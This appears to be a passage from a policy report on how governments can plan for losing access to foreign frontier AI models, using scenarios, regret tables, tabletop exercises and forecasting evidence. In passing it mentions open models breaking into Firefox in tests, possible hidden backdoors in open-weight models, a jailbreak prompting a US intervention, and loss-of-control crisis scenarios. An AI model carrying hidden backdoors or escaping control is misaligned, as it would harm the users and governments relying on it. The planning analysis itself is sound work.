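The two indicators that conflict most clearly are computing power and the open-closed gap. The US has received about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022, yet a Chinese company publishes models only three months behind the best American ones on sale. Chinese developers may be using their chips more efficiently, renting computing power abroad or training on the outputs of American models. The American advantage may also take time to show. New capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart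 and colleagues, and most of it goes to the US, so the gap could still widen before 2030.

The interventions and the gap conflict less than they seem to, because officials restricted the newest closed models for a few weeks and open models of similar ability followed some months later. None of GO-Science's five scenarios is built around that combination, and it may not last. As open models get better at hacking, restricting closed ones achieves less, and officials may become more inclined to restrict open ones too. In Epoch AI's tests, the open model GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

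The signals partly cancel out, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a planner again starts with a 50% chance of company-run access, 30% of state-gated access and 20% of open diffusion. The planner judges that interventions like those of 2026 had a 30% chance of occurring under company-run access, 60% under state-gated access and 20% under open diffusion. For a narrow gap with American developers still publishing weights, the chances are 50%, 20% and 95%, in the same order. The probability of state-gated access then falls from 30% to 24%. But China could still stop publishing weights later in the decade, so a narrow gap in 2026 might be twice as likely in the state-gated future as the planner assumed, at 40% instead of 20%. That change alone would raise the probability of state-gated access to 39%. These inputs are guesses, and reasonable people could choose others, but the public evidence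 is too weak to rule out either state-gated or company-run access.

The most useful information would be the date a government first used each frontier model. The developers and the officials who test the models know this date. If the public then waited less than about 45 days for each of the next ten releases, the June order would be working roughly as written. A wait of more than five months would be longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro took to match Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, so a planner who saw one should immediately check whether Chinese companies were still publishing their best models.

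## Testing plans against the scenarios

Ministries have to sign contracts with AI suppliers before they know who will control access to the models, but they can check how a contract would turn out in each scenario. Sometimes they find an option that does well enough in all of them, and sometimes they only learn which clause to renegotiate.

### Backcasting, stress-testing and shocks

GO-Science recommends three exercises to departments that use its 2030 scenarios: backcasting, stress-testing and considering shocks.

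In backcasting, officials work back from a future they want, noting which steps the UK controls and which it can only influence. A health minister, for example, might want hospitals to keep their AI triage running in 2030 even if a supplier withdraws. Hospitals would have to rehearse switching models in 2029, so they would need a second model, and computers to run it on, by 2028. Contracts signed in 2027 would have to let them take their data elsewhere. Somebody would also have to find out now which services depend on which model. GO-Science recommends backcasting partly because officials are biased towards actions that bring benefits soon. The roadmap leads to only one future, so officials also need to check how well it would work in the other scenarios.

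Stress-testing starts from an existing plan. Suppose a health service wants a five-year contract for triage software built on an American frontier model. In Augmented Growth, the contract works much as intended. In the Transformation Economy, two companies hold nearly the whole market, so the health service has little bargaining power at renewal. In Open Frontier, the health service pays a premium for work that cheap open-weight models do about as well. In Slow Burn, the contract saves less than expected if the savings depended on much better models arriving.

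In Take-Off, the public's six-month wait matters little for triage, because software that sorts patients well today doesn't need the newest model. The delay would do more harm to the engineers who protect the hospital's network, because a hostile state might already be using a better model.

GO-Science asks officials to consider who would gain or lose in each scenario, and what they should start, stop or change now. It also tells them to look for changes that help in more than one scenario. For example, a right to leave the contract after two years would be useful in Open Frontier and Slow Burn, and also in the Transformation Economy if the other big company wanted the business.

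The last exercise tests a plan against sudden shocks, which GO-Science sorts into three types. The right-hand column adds a version of each for access to models.

| Type of shock | GO-Science's example | A version for access |
|---|---|---|
| A policy fails | Governments and developers agree on safety checks, but nobody can evaluate a general system across all its uses | A supplier's home government ignores an access guarantee |
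| A trend stops | One company gets ahead and the other big technology companies can't catch up | Chinese developers stop publishing model weights |
| Something unexpected happens | The whole world supports the industry's safety standards | Open-weight models overtake closed ones |

Both examples in the bottom row would be good news for many people, but they could still ruin a plan. A country might spend billions on its own frontier model just before a better one became available for anyone to download.

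### How the health department used the scenarios

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted GO-Science's futures. It assumed AI would be very capable and focused on how the health and care system would deploy, govern and benefit from it. It then reinterpreted the remaining axes. For example, it used the adoption axis to consider whether wider use of AI would build British capability or lock the system into one company's platform, and the cooperation axis partly to consider whether the UK builds its AI or buys it.

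The department chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, the Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to see how the system would cope under more extreme conditions. For every scenario, officials answered the same questions about readiness, sovereignty and competitiveness, then looked at the effects on services, patients, staff and fairness. They also asked clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector in interviews whether the scenarios were credible and complete. They sorted the anonymised transcripts by theme and used them to revise the scenarios.

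The department sensibly asked the same questions each time, which made the answers comparable. Its choice of scenarios is more doubtful. The three it chose score 3, 1 and 2 for access, and it left out Open Frontier, the only one that scores 5. A plan to run hospitals on open-weight models would therefore look worse in this test than it should. Leaving out Slow Burn also makes the test easier for any plan that depends on AI getting much better. GO-Science's account of the project doesn't name a policy that failed the test, or one that the department changed because of it.

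### Choosing a supplier when access may be lost

Planners can stress-test options more precisely by scoring each one in each scenario. Suppose a country without a frontier developer has three options. It can rely on one foreign supplier. It can use that supplier but also keep an open-weight model on its own servers as a fallback, with staff who update the model and practise using it. Or it can fund a national programme to build a frontier model.

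The scores below are invented. The numbers in brackets show regret, which is how far an option's score falls below the best option's score in that future.

| Option | Company-run access | State-gated access | Open diffusion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One foreign supplier | 10 (0) | 2 (5) | 6 (2) | 5 |
| Supplier plus maintained fallback | 8 (2) | 6 (1) | 8 (0) | 2 |
| National frontier programme | 4 (6) | 7 (0) | 5 (3) | 6 |

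One way to choose is to compare how far each option falls behind the best one in its worst scenario (its largest regret) and pick the option with the smallest gap. Here that is the fallback, which is the best option only under open diffusion but is never more than 2 points behind the best. Ministers who disagree about Washington's intentions can still use this rule, because it doesn't require them to assign probabilities to the scenarios.

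Ministers who are willing to use probabilities can compare expected values instead. If they consider only the first two futures and give state-gated access a probability p, the single supplier is worth 10(1 − p) + 2p, or 10 − 8p, and the fallback is worth 8(1 − p) + 6p, or 8 − 2p. The single supplier beats the fallback only if p is below one-third. The national programme is worth 4 + 3p, so it beats the fallback only if p is above four-fifths.

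The two calculations based on the evidence of 2026 gave state-gated access a 24% and a 39% chance. With all three futures included, the fallback scores higher than the single supplier in both cases, by 7.5 to 7.0 at 24% and by 7.2 to 6.1 at 39%. At 24%, most of that lead comes from open diffusion, and without it the two options would be almost level. A ministry using these scores could choose the fallback without settling which estimate is right.

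The scores deserve more of the discussion, especially the fallback's 6 under state-gated access. If nobody has maintained the model and it fails when hospitals need it, that 6 might become a 2. The fallback's largest regret would then be 5, the same as the single supplier's. In the two-future comparison, its expected value would never be higher than the single supplier's, however likely a cut-off was. Most of the fallback's benefit comes from maintenance and practice, which are easy to cut from a budget in a quiet year.

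The single supplier's score of 2 also depends on how long a cut-off lasts. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days in 2026, and a hospital could probably get through that with paper forms and overtime, but two years would be much harder. The fallback would also lose value in a long cut-off as its model aged, particularly if Chinese developers had stopped publishing weights that could replace it.

Under the regret rule, adding an option that ministers reject can also change which of the other options wins. Suppose a consultant proposes handing all public AI services to the foreign supplier at a huge discount, with no way to leave, and ministers score this at 14, 0 and 0. Its largest regret is 8, so ministers following the rule reject it. But the proposal raises the best score under company-run access to 14, so the fallback's largest regret becomes 6 while the single supplier's stays at 5, and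 the single supplier now wins. To avoid this flaw, planners should strike out unacceptable options before they calculate any regrets.

### The options on offer in 2026

The fallback resembles what ORF Middle East recommends. It argues that countries buying AI should worry less about which model to adopt than about being able to switch later, so they should plan from the start for leaving a supplier and for systems that work together. Switching has become much more affordable. When DeepSeek V4 came out in April 2026, it cost about a seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.7. That month, Chinese models handled over 45% of the weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, up from under 2% in October 2024. OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch, though, and a hospital with certified software and trained staff would move much more slowly.

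ORF Middle East raises the main objections itself. Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal its training data or how its developers rewarded it during training, so a buyer can't rule out hidden bias or a deliberate backdoor, and exchanges one dependency for another. American trade and security agencies may also treat users of Chinese models as they treated customers of the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. An American open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo would reduce that political risk, but Ergo is about six months behind the frontier. That lag hardly matters for summarising patient notes, but it matters a lot for defending a network.

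Countries could also buy AI together. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment five days after Washington's June directive. It discusses a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware as an alternative to the American and Chinese systems. This would work only if enough middle powers agreed on common standards for buying and using AI, so that they could pool their purchasing power. Each country would be tempted to let the others bear the cost. Washington might also see the project as a threat and offer individual members better terms to leave, and the first few to accept would probably get the best terms.

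Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) recommends less ambitious coordination. Middle powers would share information about threats, form cross-border response teams and set up emergency channels in countries such as Switzerland, Singapore or the UK. They would bargain with AI companies as a group, offering customer trust and appealing to a shared interest in avoiding widespread disruption. These measures would help countries cope with attacks by people who still had access to a model, but would not replace a model that had been switched off. They would also be cheap, and middle powers could build on an existing network that includes the EU, the UK, Kenya and Japan.

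The alternative is to align with a superpower and offer it data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access. Chatham House warned on 3 June that alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Nine days later, the American directive cut off allies along with everyone else.

Under an assured-access deal, the United States would guarantee access to frontier models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. But according to Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, many countries don't consider Washington a credible long-term partner, and many governments see catastrophic AI risks as remote compared with jobs and growth. A deal seems most realistic for countries that have something the US wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. That leverage may work only once, because a company that has been threatened will look for other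 suppliers.

The earlier scores show roughly how much trust such a deal requires. Suppose the deal scores 7 under state-gated access if Washington honours it and 1 if it doesn't. Its expected score then reaches the fallback's 6 only if the chance of Washington honouring it is at least five in six. A country could ask for something that improves those odds, such as a copy of the weights on servers inside its borders, but developers that guard their weights against theft would be reluctant to agree.

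Governments in the EU, the Gulf and the Indo-Pacific have announced many projects to build national models, but many lack clear funding or the necessary expertise, according to the memo. Building a model also removes only one dependency, since its developers still need chips, data centres and power. *The Great AI Game*, by the Austrian research institute oiip, argues that almost no state could become self-sufficient in all of these. It says the realistic aim is "managed dependency", in which a country chooses whom to rely on, diversifies its suppliers and negotiates with them.

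A country can do quite well without a frontier model of its own if it first works out which services need one. A cheap open-weight model adapted to local languages may be good enough for schools and tax offices, and it is much easier to build than a competitor to Claude. That leaves a short list of uses, such as finding flaws in critical software, for which an assured-access deal is worth the diplomatic effort. The memo predicts that countries will combine assured access with domestic capacity in roughly this way. Of the options above, this mixture looks the most sensible for most countries, although they would still have to maintain the open-weight model.

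### What a government must be able to do in a crisis

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose planning for many possible AI crises at once, using a method that defence planners have long used. Planners ask what a government must be able to do across a wide range of scenarios, instead of ranking threats by likelihood and impact.

Britain's experience shows why a ranking can mislead. Pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. The UK's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years. Risks from advanced AI could easily fall outside those limits.

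Mengesha and colleagues collected published scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they chose three axes with two options each, which give eight combinations. For concentration of power, the axes are whether somebody intends the outcome, whether that actor has the authority to use the AI for this purpose, and whether the AI acts alone or needs human approval.

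Mengesha and colleagues wanted to avoid the bias in an earlier US list of capabilities, which was skewed towards terrorist attacks because 12 of the 15 national scenarios behind it concerned terrorism. Covering every combination of fixed axes makes that kind of bias easier to spot. But they favoured the more severe scenarios when several fitted one combination. Four classes of eight would give 32 scenarios, but they refer to 28 in one place and 29 in another.

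Next they listed 65 government capabilities, each made up of an action and a target. For example, "contain" and "deployment" combine to mean cutting off a model that people are already using. For each scenario, the raters asked whether the capability was needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. The raters had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

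They then applied five decision rules, which suit governments with different attitudes to risk.

| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It is needed, helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
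| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten humanity's existence |

A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it counts. Two kinds of coordination, getting the responsible institutions to act and acting jointly with other countries, rank at or near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues tentatively conclude that a government could start on these before it has settled how much risk to accept. They suggest two inexpensive steps, naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators would take part in a response.

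The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five count capabilities that help only partly. "Getting institutions to act" is so general that it will help a little in nearly any crisis. Under decisive-only, the one rule that requires a major effect, it counts in just 4% of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model ranks first at 32%. When judging a capability, the raters also assumed that any capability that takes over from it would be in place. This probably raises coordination's score, since coordinating people is much more useful when they have the tools to stop an attack. A government that only appointed a lead agency would have followed the top of the ranking but might still be unable to switch anything off.

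More worryingly, the raters thought that governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail. The gap between what the scenarios required and what governments could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was only 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can handle part of the response.

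Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are weak evidence. They did the rating themselves, and their scores for crises that no state has faced are informed guesses. A full exercise would take thousands of expert judgements. They tried using language models as raters, but say that someone would first have to check the models against human experts. The method also measures what governments need rather than what any particular government has, and it doesn't show when to start funding it. Giving every scenario equal weight also favours the kinds of future that appear most often in the library. Most of its scenarios imply a world closer to Take-Off than to Slow Burn, although each fits at least two of GO-Science's five futures.

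None of the four classes covers the loss of a foreign model, which is the main gap for a country worried about access. Concentration of power comes closest, but one scenario in that class, "Winning the AGI Race", had no indispensable capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either the list is incomplete or the problem isn't one for emergency response. Planners could add a fifth class, with axes for whether the cut-off lasts weeks or years, whether it affects one supplier or all, and whether it comes with notice. The shutdown of June 2026 would be the short, single-supplier, no-notice case. Planners could use the other seven combinations to find which capabilities, such as spare computing power or a tested fallback, a country needs only for longer cut-offs.

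### A workshop in Ottawa

Planners use workshops and tabletop exercises to find out whether officials would notice a crisis, agree that it was serious and call the right person, which a table of scores can't show.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They discussed scenarios that were already written instead of playing roles, so the exercise was less structured than a tabletop game.

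The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers to get 30 scenarios. They picked five, ranging from AI that has barely improved by 2030 to a superintelligence that nobody controls. They favoured extreme futures because they thought governments were neglecting them.

The discussion of who would control a superintelligence is the most relevant to access. One group considered an American superintelligence and expected many people to use it through paid services, while its owner kept the most advanced and dangerous uses for itself. Another group considered a Chinese superintelligence and found no benefits. Several of its members relied on the United States being Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested hoping to be on America's good side. Canadians lost access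 to two American models 15 months later. A second workshop could usefully include a scenario in which a friendly supplier becomes unreliable.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort the resulting policies into "no regrets" actions, which help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which prevent the worst outcome in a particular one. The "no regrets" actions include better cyber defences and incident monitoring, and the "necessary bets" include a power to prevent the creation of superintelligence anywhere. Planners would normally carry out the "no regrets" actions and only prepare the "necessary bets", but Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that AI may develop too fast for that and that governments may need to start on both.

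That is reasonable for emergency plans that take years to negotiate. But some of the bets conflict. For a stall, the list includes removing regulations that slow AI adoption, while for the next scenario, in which AI approaches human level, it includes international limits on how much of society countries automate. A government can draft both policies but can't fully carry out both, so at some point it still has to judge which future is more likely.

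### Cabinet exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that put officials under more pressure. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to a crisis over two turns.

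In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The players had some influence over that company, and some of their proposals involved restricting access to the model. In the second turn, a rival open-weight model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards, so influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped. Each session therefore tested access restrictions both in a future where they might work and in one where they would achieve very little.

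The officials lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed a threshold in advance. They didn't know how exposed their critical systems were, so they couldn't decide which to protect first. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. The participants found that specific advice for the organisations most at risk was more useful than either a broad public warning or saying nothing.

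The sessions also showed a drawback of national programmes that the score of 7 in the earlier table doesn't reflect. Acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting a government failure and damaging a strategic asset. The cabinet also had no trustworthy way to test the model, so it relied on the company's own assessment of the risk. A country that builds a national champion should probably have someone outside the company test its models, and should make disclosure a condition of public funding before a crisis occurs.

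The three groups raised similar issues, but they were all responding to the same script, and a script about a state-backed developer is bound to prompt discussion of such developers. Independent testing was among the priorities that emerged, and testing models is the AI Security Institute's own work. The delay over the crisis threshold is better evidence because it shows how the officials behaved, not only what they recommended.

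### The Intelligence Rising games

The organisers of the European sessions wrote the crisis that officials faced, but in Intelligence Rising the players create much of the trouble for each other. The game usually has four teams, which play governments such as the US and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A full game takes four to five hours, though the creators have shortened it to about three. They consider the board game more instructive than their online version.

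*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, according to their 2024 preprint. Teams repeatedly fell into races and formed rival blocs, and cooperation was hard. Governments tended to react to events instead of getting ahead of them. The US government's response in June 2026 fits this pattern, since officials intervened over a jailbreak after the model was already on sale.

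The same designers wrote the rules for all 43 games, and the researchers interpreting the games had helped to run them, so the games are not independent observations of how an AI race would go. Players may also race because they think that is the point of the game. The games are better for showing players how a sensible move by one team can look like a threat to another. For example, a ministry planning to restrict exports of a model could watch how the teams playing its allies respond.

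Developers and funders have begun to use similar games to test their own plans. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) describes Science 2030, a role-playing simulation that tests plans for AI in science over five years. Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency helped present it in June 2026.

Neither the Canadian workshop nor the European sessions rehearsed what officials would do if a foreign supplier switched off a model that their own services depended on. A health ministry could rehearse this in an afternoon. The organiser would give the players an email from the supplier marked 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the time at which Anthropic received its order. The players would have to find out which hospitals were affected, who could authorise the switch to the fallback, and whether anyone on the weekend shift knew how to make the switch.

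## Whether scenario planning improves decisions

A health ministry that rehearses losing its AI supplier will probably find out which hospitals depend on the model. It is harder to tell whether the rehearsal improves the ministry's decisions. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies said they used scenarios. More than thirty years later, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched for experiments on how scenario planning affects managers' judgement and found three, all with students as participants (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*).

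### Experiments with students

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested whether scenarios make people less sure of their forecasts. MBA students forecast figures such as a company's profit margin, with a range around each forecast, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Wider ranges help if people start out too confident, as experts often do. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, report that when political experts were 100% certain of an event, it happened only 80% of the time. Wider ranges are better only up to a point, though, because anyone can avoid being wrong by giving an enormous one. The experiment had no control group, so some students may have widened their ranges just because they had spent longer on the question.

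Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did use a control group and got the opposite result. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like Chicago's murder rate and the world's population decades ahead. Students who read scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest the results may differ because only one study had a control group, or because the MBA students knew more about their topics. If familiarity is the reason, reading scenarios could make officials who are new to AI overconfident, since they are more like the undergraduates.

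Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, in 252 graduate management students. An official with this bias might approve a supplier whose service works 98% of the time but reject one whose service fails 2% of the time. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but this result is less convincing because the students rated that quality themselves, and people who have just worked through an elaborate method have some reason to think it helped.

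A later experiment, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business simulation in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Those who had analysed several scenarios were better at switching, mainly because they came to believe in a new strategy, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing. Such help could be useful to a ministry with a failing supplier. But the game always rewarded switching, so it can't show whether scenarios also lead people to abandon a strategy they should have kept.

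Students are cheap to recruit and easy to assign to groups at random, so these experiments are good at isolating a psychological effect. But the experiments can't show whether the effect also occurs in a ministry, where officials may have twenty years of experience, a budget to defend and a minister who has already announced the policy.

### Working experts and real companies

Phadnis and colleagues ran experiments at three American transport agencies, where executives, government planners and other specialists judged real investments in roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. Participants answered the same questions before seeing any scenario, after spending a morning on one scenario, and after spending an afternoon comparing all of them.

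At an ocean port, experts changed 198 of 285 judgements after studying a scenario, but their average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. The changes tended to match the scenario each expert had studied. When experts changed their judgement of an investment that was useful in their scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. For investments that were wasteful in their scenario, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall.

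That is good evidence that people take scenarios seriously, but it also shows the risk of using only one. A minister who reads a single story about an AI race will probably become more supportive of whatever would help win it.

At a federal agency, 27 experts chose between four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The options ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later. After the experts saw several scenarios, the share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. For AI, a similar shift might mean choosing a two-year contract over a five-year one.

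This is the most useful finding for planners, but it has weaknesses. None of the three experiments had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. The questionnaire identified which options were more flexible, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The statistical test treated 351 answers from only 27 people as independent, so the result is less certain than it looks. Flexibility also costs money, and nobody will know for decades whether the agencies would have done better to build the specific projects straight away.

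Evidence on results comes from companies. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that firms using scenario planning grew faster, were more profitable and earned a higher return on capital. As Phadnis and colleagues point out, profitability may instead lead firms to use scenario planning. Profitable companies can more easily afford a planning department. Good managers might also use scenarios and run their companies well without the scenarios contributing much. When firms choose whether to use scenario planning, comparing their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

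### When a good story feels too likely

The main psychological objection to scenarios is that detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. That second probability can't be more than 1, so the two events together can't be likelier than the first alone. People who judge the combination likelier commit the conjunction error.

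Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States will cut allies off from a frontier model before 2030, and that a Chinese theft of model weights would be the reason in a quarter of those cases. The chance of a cut-off caused by theft is then 5%. But after reading a gripping account of such a theft, the official might put that chance at 25%, which is higher than the 20% chance of a cut-off for any reason. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of people who think a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause.

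Refusing to give scenarios probabilities, as Wack's school did, doesn't prevent this, because readers easily mistake a plausible story for a probable one.

Working through several stories can also make people's probability estimates inconsistent. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that after scenario exercises, experts gave competing outcomes probabilities that added up to more than one. Each future seemed reasonable while the expert was thinking about it. Five mutually exclusive futures at 30% each, for instance, add up to 150%. An analyst can scale the numbers down to 100%, but if the most vivid future gained the most from the exercise, it will still have too large a share.

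Open-minded experts, who were the better forecasters in Tetlock's study, were prone to this confusion, according to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised closed-minded experts, they changed their views by only 19% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, compared with 59% for open-minded experts. The closed-minded group therefore has the most to gain from imagining other futures, but may be the hardest to persuade. After seeing one scenario, experts at the port in Phadnis's study changed 37% of the judgements they had been certain about, compared with 71% of all judgements. That gap is partly due to the measure, since somebody who is already certain can't become more confident.

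Schoemaker knew about the conjunction error and thought planners could exploit it. Most people are too sure that the future will resemble their main expectation. A detailed story about a different future feels more likely than it should, which offsets some of that overconfidence. This is a reasonable defence of using several contrasting stories, but not of using a single story, which might just replace one overconfident expectation with another.

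### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock want to keep the stories but get the probabilities from skilled forecasters, who would answer a cluster of short-term questions attached to each scenario. Every question has to pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. The question "Will China threaten American interests?" fails the test.

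The questions have to be short-term because even the best forecasters do little better than guessing about events three to five years away. The clusters also differ from the indicators in the earlier chapters because planners can get a warning from a change in a forecast before the event happens.

For a scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050, they suggested asking whether China would control a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea by the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Neither happened, but this is weak evidence against the scenario, because China could still dominate the world by 2050. Writing questions that help tell the scenarios apart is much harder than writing questions with clear answers.

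Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a simplified version. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) wrote three scenarios for 2025 based on whether tensions between the US and China rose and whether the AI industry boomed. They broke the scenarios into predictors, found statistics for each predictor, and asked a crowd of forecasters, mostly graduate students, what those statistics would be. They measured how far the crowd's forecast for each statistic departed from a projection of its past trend, in units of the projection's 95% confidence interval.

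The table shows their five predictors. The plus and minus signs and the averages in the bottom row are added here. A plus means the expected departure favours the scenario.

| Predictor | Domestic & Securitized (tension, AI decline) | Virtually Integrated (calm, AI boom) | Tense Economic-Security Balance (tension, AI boom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Pentagon spending on AI research | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
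| Commercial spending on AI research | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Migration of skilled workers | +0.3 | −0.3 | Not used |
| Remote work in technology | −5.2 | +5.2 | Not used |
| Simple average | −0.86 | +0.86 | +0.33 |

Page and colleagues judged that the two tense futures were ahead, and by 2025 the world did look most like the third scenario, with a booming AI industry and worse relations with China. But a simple average would have picked the calm future, because the pandemic had sent remote work far above its trend. Without remote work, the third scenario comes first. Page and colleagues chose not to calculate a total for each scenario, because they had too few predictors and choosing weights would have added errors. That was sensible, but someone still had to use judgement to get from the forecasts to a likely future.

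CSET later checked the crowd's forecasts for 16 statistics. The crowd's average error was 0.28, compared with 0.54 for a projection from past data. The crowd was more accurate than the projection on nine statistics, less accurate on two and about equally accurate on five. In 2020, for example, the projection for US-China trade was $635 billion, the crowd's forecast was $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion.

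The projection was easy to beat, though, because its formula didn't account for the pandemic, which the forecasters were living through. On remote jobs for software engineers, the formula's error was 1.6 and the crowd's was 0.1. Without that statistic, the crowd's error is still lower, at about 0.29 compared with 0.47 for the formula. CSET also warns that the sample was small and that some forecasters may have seen part of the data they were forecasting.

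In a second trial, CSET interviewed 17 officials and experts about the future of relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, then compared their forecasts with those of nearly 400 other people. The interviewees who expected relations to improve also forecast higher revenue for big technology companies and larger Pentagon contracts with them. The larger group agreed with the pessimists on both. This method is a good way to find out what people actually disagree about. CSET called the trial a proof of concept and didn't test whether it improved anyone's decisions.

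The forecasting half of the combination has stronger evidence. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that, in a four-year series of tournaments, less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% compared with a control group. According to Collins in *Better forecasting*, the same project also trained some forecasters in scenario development. They were taught to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, but also to make their probabilities add up to 100%. The published gain came from a module on avoiding biases, so it isn't evidence for scenarios.

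Accurate forecasts help only if officials use them. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study that found policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts from two US government tournaments. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which succeeded CSET's platform, collected about 200,000 forecasts from 3,433 people and scored 298 questions before it closed, according to RAND's archive. The initiative also produced *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, the most detailed recent guide to combining scenario planning with forecasting. Because the initiative has closed, a ministry that wants to follow the guide may have to find its own forecasters.

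Page and colleagues also warn that forecasters might distort their answers to get the policy they want. This would matter more for AI than for most subjects, since many of the best-informed people work for companies the policy would affect.

### The record in AI

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story from 2021, is the usual example of a successful AI scenario. More than a year before ChatGPT, he anticipated popular chatbots, models that reason in writing before they answer, and developers getting better results by spending more computing power on each answer. These count as successes because few people were discussing any of them at the time. But readers remember this story partly because it did well, and they have forgotten many others from 2021. Kokotajlo also gave no probabilities for the story's details, so readers can count his hits and misses but can't tell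 how much either should surprise him.

*AI 2027*, which he wrote with four others, is too recent to judge as a whole, because its most important events take place from January 2027 onwards. Some earlier details can be checked. In the story, China pools its AI development around one company during 2026, but in reality Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba still compete. On the other hand, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, nine months before the fictional OpenBrain does the same with Agent-2. The story's claim that AI makes research 50% faster by early 2026 is nearly impossible to check from outside, because nobody can observe how fast the same company would have worked without AI.

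By early 2026, Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, had moved his AGI estimate to about 2030, a change Sarma and colleagues call healthy. The change is also a reason to read *AI 2027* as a possible path rather than his current forecast. But AI then progressed a great deal in 2026, so the revision doesn't prove that the original date was too early.

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of AI forecasts found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had predicted a best score of 32% on the FrontierMath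 benchmark by the end of the year, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

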